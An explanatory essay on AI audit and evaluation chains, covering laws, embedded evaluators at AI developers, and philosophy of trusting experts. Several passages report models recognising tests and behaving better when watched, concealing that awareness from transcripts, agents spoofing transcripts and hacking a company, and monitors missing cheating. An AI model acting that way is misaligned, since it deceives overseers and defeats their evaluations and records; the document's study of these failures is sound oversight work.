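# Assurance when the overseer cannot inspect the evidence: oversight chains in AI auditing and third-party evaluation

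## What is an oversight chain?

An oversight chain is the sequence of parties that evidence about a system passes through before someone decides what to do about it. Such chains are common outside computing. A bank lending against a company's accounts relies on an auditor, who relies on a valuer for the buildings and on the company's own ledgers for most of the rest. When the system is an AI model, the person deciding may be a regulator, a judge, a company director or a government buyer. Few of them could interpret the raw evidence themselves, so they depend on auditors and evaluation organisations, which depend on records supplied by the developer.

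### One summary, traced back to its source

In a hypothetical case, an official in a state health department must decide whether the state's university laboratories may buy access to a new AI model now or only after the developer adds safeguards. The official, a lawyer by training, has a week to decide and a two-page summary to work from. The summary's main claim is that the model gives no serious help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

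A consulting firm wrote the summary of a longer report, which the firm signed. Nobody at the firm has ever tested a language model on biology, so it hired an evaluation organisation and adopted the conclusion of the specialists there. The specialists read transcripts that the developer sent them, but did not watch the tests. The developer had selected the transcripts from logs kept by its own software, which cover what the model did over a few days in a test setting. There are six steps from the model to the decision, and something different can go wrong at each.

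(1) The model's behaviour in the test may be unrepresentative. Perhaps the testers asked single blunt questions, whereas a person with bad intentions would keep trying for weeks. A newer worry is that the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this by adding one line to a prompt, telling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The result comes from one test environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own figures for the related Mythos 5.2 also suggest that awareness of a test affects behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge using readouts of the model's internal states tied its awareness of a test to a concrete choice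 it made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An official would learn from this evidence that the test may mislead, but not by how much.

(2) The records kept may have been altered, by someone or by the model itself. They may also be incomplete, which is easier to overlook because an unaltered record can still cover only part of what happened. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the example of a program that stops reading a long web page at a fixed size limit and then computes a digital fingerprint of what it has read. The fingerprint is correct, but it is evidence only about the first part of the page. Transcripts are also incomplete, since they hold only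 what the model wrote down. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so a specialist reading the transcripts would hardly ever have seen it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

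(3) The records handed over may be incomplete. The developer might send only transcripts from the version it sells, with safety filters switched on, and none from the less restricted version its staff use. Every transcript would be genuine, but the specialists would have no way of knowing what else to ask for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls the difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing the "completeness problem" and treats it as the core difficulty for the most demanding audits.

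(4) The specialists' analysis can miss a fault even when the evidence is in the transcripts, for example because the model spread its help over a dozen harmless-looking answers. Automated tools miss things too. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, revised it several times and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still warns that the monitor may miss some cases and that its counts are lower bounds.

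(5) The consulting firm writes its report. The specialists write that the model "helped with two of the harder stages". After the developer comments on a draft, the firm looks for wording that everyone will accept, and the signed report reads "limited help, broadly in line with public sources". This softens the finding, though nobody has lied. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about AI tests rarely lets an outsider tell whether negative findings "were softened or withheld".

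(6) The official reads the summary and decides what to do. The long report limits its conclusion to one version of the model, working in English and without web search. If the summary leaves out those limits, the official never learns of them. (The institute's "lower bound" is the kind of phrase that is easily left out.) Even if the summary is accurate and alarming and the official understands it, nothing may happen, because the department has no power to act or because nobody's job is to follow up.

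Several of these problems can occur in a single investigation. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR disclosed that agents had spoofed small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, that OpenAI had set the dates in scope and could redact non-public material, and that the volume of data had forced METR to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

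### The four roles

The official is the overseer, the person or body that must decide but cannot examine the evidence directly. The consulting firm is the assurer, which signs the opinion the overseer relies on and may itself lack technical expertise. The evaluation organisation is the technical intermediary, which examines the evidence and reports on it. An individual specialist or an AI tool can also fill this role. The developer is the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices are being examined.

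These are roles, and one body may fill two of them. If the evaluation organisation had signed the opinion itself, it would have been both intermediary and assurer. A more awkward overlap is common in algorithmic auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, where the auditee runs them and the auditor reviews the evidence it submits. Under indirect verification, the auditee is also its own technical intermediary. Lam and colleagues, several of whom work for an auditing company, still build their framework on indirect verification. It costs less where the auditee already has an internal audit team, and they argue that auditors who run tests themselves may lack the critical distance to judge their own testing. They acknowledge that direct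 assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. The point about distance is fair, but leaving the tests to the party with the most to lose from a bad result is a serious drawback.

Being from outside the company does not settle a person's role either. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing "first-party" work, as if the company had done it. Accountants make a similar distinction. IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), guidance from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants on a standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026, separates an expert whom the auditor engages from a "management's expert", whose work helps the client prepare its accounts. The same biologist could fill either role,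 but the board treats what a management's expert produces like any other information from the client.

A chain can also gain links, possibly without the overseer's knowledge. An expert may hire a second expert, in which case IESBA expects the accountant to assess both. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act may also contract out parts of the work that need expertise on algorithms.

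### Evaluation, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues use the term "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. For example, asking a model questions about pathogens and scoring its answers is an evaluation.

An audit checks claims or practices against a criterion. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the auditor gathers information about an object and judges objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that someone must define those requirements before the audit begins. Lam and colleagues want the audit to end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act.

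A certification is a formal statement from a third party that someone has demonstrated conformity with the requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest, as a user, in the object being certified. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

In the invented summary, "no serious help" is an audit outcome only if someone fixed in advance how much help counts as serious. Otherwise, it is an evaluation result, and "serious" is the specialists' or the firm's own judgment. A certificate would not solve this problem, because a model can fully conform to a weak requirement.

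Actual usage is much looser. Lam and colleagues found "audit" used for journalists' testing of systems from outside, checks by a company's own staff, and much in between. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" when the examination also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work with deep access to non-public information. An overseer can therefore infer very little from the label on a report. "Attestation" is even less clear because it has two unrelated meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for the issuing of a statement of conformity, while computer engineers, and Ghanem and Al-Bander, use it for technical proof that a given program ran on given inputs and that nobody altered its record.

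### Why the overseer does not look for itself

Writing about mobile networks in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024) observe that hardly anyone has the expertise or tools to judge whether a digital system is reliable, and that even experts often lack access to the information they would need. People therefore rely on organisations to make the judgement and label the product. Lack of expertise and lack of access are separate obstacles, and for AI there is a third, lack of time. Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place, so it helps to identify which ones a particular overseer faces.

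More documents don't help an overseer who lacks the expertise to judge them. If the developer sent the health official every transcript, the official still couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one. The official needs someone who can, either on staff or hired from outside. Brundage and colleagues say that most governments struggle to build and keep a large enough expert staff. In accounting, IESBA treats work beyond an accountant's expertise as a threat to professional conduct and the use of an outside expert as a possible safeguard, but it warns of a further threat if the accountant cannot understand and explain the expert's conclusions. In a new field, the usual signs of a good expert, such as a professional body or a public reputation, may not exist yet.

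Overseers may also lack access to the evidence, a problem that more expertise would not solve. Some evidence is kept secret for commercial reasons and some for security. A transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous to share, as are details that would help a thief steal the model. The remedies are legal rights to see the material and arrangements for seeing it safely. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Researchers are also working on ways to check a claim without disclosing the evidence behind it.

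Some overseers have good staff and full access but cannot get through the material before they must decide. They need sampling, automation or more people. Findings can also go out of date, since a developer may change the model after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to carry a validity period, after which nobody should rely on it without another review. Disclosure laws and training for officials do not address these timing problems.

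### Trust, independence and error

Three questions apply to every chain of this kind, however many links it has.

The official trusts the firm, and the firm trusts the specialists, but trust at one link does not automatically justify trust at the next. Adding another checker helps only to a point. Lam and colleagues use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" for this problem, in which suspicion moves from the audited organisation to its auditors, who then need auditing themselves. The regress has to stop somewhere. That could be at a track record, a penalty for being wrong, or a test that anyone can repeat, though some of these are better stopping points than others.

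In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a link in the chain is independent if it is free from another party's control or authority, and impartial if it is objective about the outcome. A developer's own tester can therefore be impartial without being independent. A technical intermediary's independence depends on whether the auditee can influence its appointment, pay, access, methods or publication. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider this only part of independence. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on whether an AI tool used in the audit shares components with the system under audit, and on who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone seeking an undeserved good opinion needs to succeed on only one count. An audit scores 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor uses the auditee's own model to examine the auditee's self-reported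 logs. They concede that a 2 on one scale may not mean the same as a 2 on another, so the lowest grade may not mark the weakest point. The rule can still catch problems with tools and evidence that a check on fees alone would miss.

Some errors stop at the next link in the chain, because a competent assurer sends back a sloppy analysis. Others pass through unchanged, and each link can add errors of its own. A later party can rarely restore what an earlier one lost unless it goes back to the source. If the health official is uneasy and pays a second evaluation organisation to read the same transcripts, it may well find a fault that the first one overlooked, but it cannot find anything in transcripts that the developer never sent.

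## Who relies on whom in AI audits today?

In most arrangements in force in December 2026, the audited company chooses who checks it, supplies the evidence and has some say over what outsiders read. The arrangements differ more in what the overseer receives and can check. The European Commission receives the full audit report on a large platform and can then examine the evidence behind it, whereas Illinois will receive a copy that the developer has already redacted. When an evaluator works inside Anthropic or OpenAI by agreement with the company, neither party has to report anything to a public authority.

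### European law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess the risks that its recommendation algorithms create.

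The platform chooses its auditor. The firm may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months or audited it under the Act for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. When the firm subcontracts the work on algorithms, the Commission's detailed audit rules count the subcontractor as part of the auditing organisation. The Commission then relies on the firm that signs the audit, the firm relies on the subcontractor, and the subcontractor relies on the platform's own data.

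The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may cut confidential passages from the published version, which is the only one researchers and users can see, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the cuts. The Commission can also order access to the platform's databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to examine them, so if it doubts the report, it can check it without relying on the auditor. In an ordinary year, though, it depends on the auditor for most of what it knows.

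The EU's AI Act sets up different oversight chains for different kinds of AI system. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts such a system on the market. For most of these uses, the provider tests the system itself, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity, so it is auditee, technical intermediary and assurer at once. A national authority can later demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Until an authority does so, a company that buys a recruitment tool relies on the provider's own assessment.

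Providers hire an outside certifier, called a notified body, for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed independent certification. A member state vets and designates each notified body. The notified body sees the documentation and the data used for training and testing, and it can run its own tests. It can access the trained model's parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It needs the provider's agreement to subcontract any of the work, even to a specialist. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

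General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, fall under separate rules. A developer whose model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate the model and report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A code of practice from July 2025 also commits the developers that signed it to using independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a suitable one. Under these arrangements, the developer again assembles the oversight chain. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself. Article 92 of the Act allows it to demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

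Under the EU AI Act, as under the Digital Services Act, the overseer can choose the technical intermediary itself and compel the auditee to give it access. The Commission will still depend on outside expertise to use this power. In 2025 the AI Office issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help evaluating dangerous capabilities, and METR lists technical assistance to the office among its partnerships.

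### New York City, Illinois and California

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Either the employer or the vendor can commission the audit, and they supply the data.

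The main calculation is simple. The auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary with these figures. But the law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach, so by the definitions in the previous section the exercise is closer to an evaluation than an audit. Nor does the employer have to file the full report with the city department that enforces the law. An applicant and a city official start from the same web page. (How employers complied in practice is a matter for the later section on algorithmic audits.)

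Illinois will require developers of the largest AI models to have independent audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

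The auditor must have "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety". The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. A named lead auditor signs the report, which must cover the audit method, the developer's internal controls, any conflicts of interest, and whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated. The developer chooses the auditor. It also writes much of the standard, because the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for a safety framework, and the developer drafts that framework. The Act prescribes the framework's topics, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft, but gives the developer wide discretion over where to set the thresholds. A developer could therefore pass its audit by following a lenient framework.

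Illinois's rules on what the state receives are weaker than its rules on who may audit. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Morrison Foerster's account mentions no explicit right for the state to see that version, though the developer is presumably required to keep it so that someone can request it later. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but regulators would ordinarily see only the redacted copy available to the public. That is much less access than the Commission has under the Digital Services Act.

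Large developers must send the agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule they agree with the agency. Illinois will therefore have an audited report with parts missing and a confidential summary that no auditor has signed. The Act also protects employees who disclose serious dangers, so the attorney general can get information without going through the developer's management or the auditor.

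California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York State's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, do not require audits. A large developer in California publishes its own framework, reports how far it involved outside evaluators, and may redact what it publishes for reasons such as trade secrets or security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence while empowering government to check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" came from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The group's June 2025 report recommended third-party risk assessment and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. SB 53 adopted the group's advice on disclosure more fully than its advice on verification. *Trust but Verify*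 concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the assurers rather than the developers. SB 813 would have the state license private "independent verification organisations" to examine developers' safety measures, and as introduced it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The developer would still choose among the licensed bodies, so it would keep some influence over the appointment, though less. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. A register would help an overseer find out who signed an opinion and whether anyone had complained about them, but it would not entitle auditors to see evidence such as a developer's logs.

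### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators of frontier models mostly tested them through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, argues that this misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like that of some employees. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea.

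Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong and independence from the company, which rules out holding its equity.

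Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR charges nothing. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic does supply computing resources, which during METR's first large assessment there were free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis.

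METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, but the company can require redactions in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. The weak point is that Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), decides whether a given passage falls within the categories.

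Anthropic's right to redact was broader still in METR's first major report under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company could redact "any non-public information", but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. The terms may differ because the work began on 12 August, two months before the October statement. The terms printed at the head of a report are a better guide to what governed it than a company's general announcement.

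Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. Both work on site, but bank examiners work for the regulator, and banks must admit them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and it reports to the public instead of to an authority that could order changes. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government support in those areas would make the evaluators' position more like that of bank examiners.

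OpenAI's version is more restricted. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company set out seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ, so the label "OpenAI's embedded evaluators" covers more than one arrangement.

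Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

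Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, however serious the finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. The committee therefore has the fullest view of any overseer, since no regulator gets the same document. It is formally independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. To partly offset these limits, Transluce will disclose every access request that OpenAI declined and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

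Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

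Under an unusual clause, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (OpenAI calls this confirmation "attestation", a word that already has other meanings.) If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule has a defensible purpose, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an employee's warning can count as evidence on its own. The clause matters most when no document supports what the employee said.

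METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample both the model at different stages and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's researchers study the internal workings of models, and OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks like contract work. In the previous section's terms, work for the auditee's own use is closer to consultancy than to third-party assessment, even though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

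Critics have focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.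 However, he concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's stronger pledge.

That conclusion is hard to dispute, because Transluce agrees that it has less access than an employee. The pilots are also much shorter than the continuous assessments GovAI's researchers recommended, which would include detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

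The auditee's influence begins before testing starts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Apollo's brief accordingly consists of four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion." Testing a definite claim is good practice, and an assessor may well find it false. But a fault that bears on none of the claims can fall outside the assessment, and readers of the report may not notice that nobody looked for it.

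### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government-funded technical intermediaries. Their staff do not depend on developers for salaries or on donors for grants, but they rely on developers' cooperation for access.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes test OpenAI's systems. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had moved on to attacking its agents to find security flaws. UK AISI had been testing safeguards since May, including those on GPT-5. Both worked closely with OpenAI's engineers in rapid cycles of testing and repair. This helps safety because a developer can fix weaknesses before release. However, the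 institutes are also partly helping to build the safeguards they assess, and their results can describe a version that no longer exists.

OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and cited its own testing campaigns as confirmation. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The British government, like any customer, relied on OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked.

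Some evaluations don't need the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement". The developers could not choose the evaluators, limit the questions or cut the text. But an evaluator working without the company sees only what the company has released, and not its internal logs or training records.

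The same few people and organizations appear across these arrangements. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, assists the EU's AI Office, and partners with the British institute that also helps to fund it. *Trust but Verify* lists among its authors an employee of Transluce and a former California Supreme Court justice who has since joined Anthropic. An overseer who compares reports from seemingly separate chains may therefore be hearing more than once from the same people, with the same methods and blind spots. This overlap is not improper, and a young field has few specialists.

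### The arrangements side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Raw evidence" means the system itself or its underlying records.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who can see raw evidence | Who sees only a report | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audit | Platform | Platform | Auditor and subcontractors; Commission on demand | Public | Platform, in the public version only |
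| AI Act, most high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Nobody; provider assesses itself | Provider | Provider; national authority on request | Buyers, who get a declaration | No audit report to redact |
| AI Act, notified bodies (products from August 2028) | Provider, from a designated list | Provider | Notified body; national authority on request | Buyers, who get a certificate | No public audit report |
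| AI Act, Commission evaluation of general-purpose models | Commission | Commission | AI Office and its experts | Public, if the Commission publishes | Commission |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Auditor | City and applicants, who get a summary | Employer need publish only the summary |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Auditor | State and public | Developer, in both copies |
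| California SB 53 | No audit required | No audit required | Developer | State and public | Developer, in published documents |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic supplies tokens | METR | Public | Anthropic, in set categories under the October terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, within agreed scope | Board committee (in full); public (redacted) | OpenAI, on request; no results on internal-only models |
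| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Terms on fees not part of the published summary | Apollo, within agreed scope | Public | OpenAI, on request, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| UK and US government institutes | Government, with the developer's consent | Government | Institute, as far as the developer allows | Public, where the institute publishes | Depends on the agreement with the developer |

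## How can a non-expert judge an expert?

Neither the health official in the earlier example nor the consulting firm that signed the report can tell a dangerous transcript from a textbook answer, so each depends on someone else's judgement. Philosophers have long asked whether such dependence can be rational, and John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a good place to start.

### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

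Hardwig considers a layperson, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, believes it. B has not done the research and could not do it, cannot weigh A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that B can still be rational, because B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim. B's reasons are about A, not the claim. For example, B may know that A has spent years investigating the question.

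Hardwig mainly argues that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts, because nobody has the time or talent to examine all the evidence. Even experts can't avoid relying on others. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If physicists must take each other's word within a single paper, a lawyer in a health department can hardly avoid relying on experts.

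The argument holds only if a chain of appeals to authority ends with someone who has the evidence. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is any good, but Hardwig points out that this only extends B's reliance on experts. Suppose the official trusts the firm, the firm trusts the specialists, and the specialists have seen only the transcripts the developer picked. Then perhaps nobody outside the developer has the evidence for "no serious help", even if each act of trust was sensible.

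Hardwig also accepts that laypeople cannot defer to experts if they cannot find out who the experts are. When the best experts disagree, he advises suspending judgement where possible. This advice is of little use to an official with a week to decide, since postponing the purchase is also a decision.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Alvin Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind, in reply to Hardwig, who has described it that way. He imagines a novice facing two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use to choose between them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

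A novice can seldom follow an expert's argument but can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are weak signs of expertise, since a coached witness has both. Judges in experiments on AI debate have to rely on similar signs. In the health official's case, the specialists might write that the model helped with two hard stages of growing a pathogen, and the developer might reply that textbooks give the same help. The official could at least see whether the specialists then named a step that the textbooks leave out. But most oversight chains deliver a single report, with no reply from an opposing expert. An overseer who wants this kind of evidence has to arrange the exchange, perhaps by asking the developer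 for a written reply and letting the specialists answer it.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Let H be the claim that a model's safeguards work. The weight of one evaluator's report in favour of H is a ratio:

P(evaluator reports H, if H is true) / P(evaluator reports H, if H is false)

With invented figures of 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3, so an official who started at even odds should now be 75% confident. If a second evaluator then agrees, the effect on the official's confidence depends on how likely that agreement was, given the first report, if H is true and if H is false. An evaluator that mostly repeats the first one's conclusion might agree 80% of the time in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the official should stay at 75%. An evaluator that ran its own tests might agree 90% of the time when H is true and 45% when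 H is false, a ratio of 2. Multiplying the two evaluators' ratios gives 6, which raises the official's confidence to about 86%.

So before counting how many evaluators agree, an overseer should ask whether the second evaluator would have noticed if the first was wrong. A novice can often find out by asking whether the second evaluator ran its own tests or relied on the first one's report. Because there are so few specialists in AI evaluation, even those who never copy each other may miss the same problems.

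Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, because a certifying body vouches that someone has mastered what the certifiers consider basic. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the certifiers' knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions as evidence that a field can have many credentials but doubtful expertise.

AI auditing has few credentials. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) reported a shortage of qualified auditors and predicted that certificate programmes would compete by lowering their standards. The market has not solved the problem since. In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, founder of the auditing firm BABL AI, complains that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". According to the article, a large company that needs an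 evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. Brown is not neutral, because he would gain from an accreditation scheme that kept weaker rivals out. Still, Illinois will soon require auditors with "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety", and there is no generally accepted examination or licence to demonstrate it.

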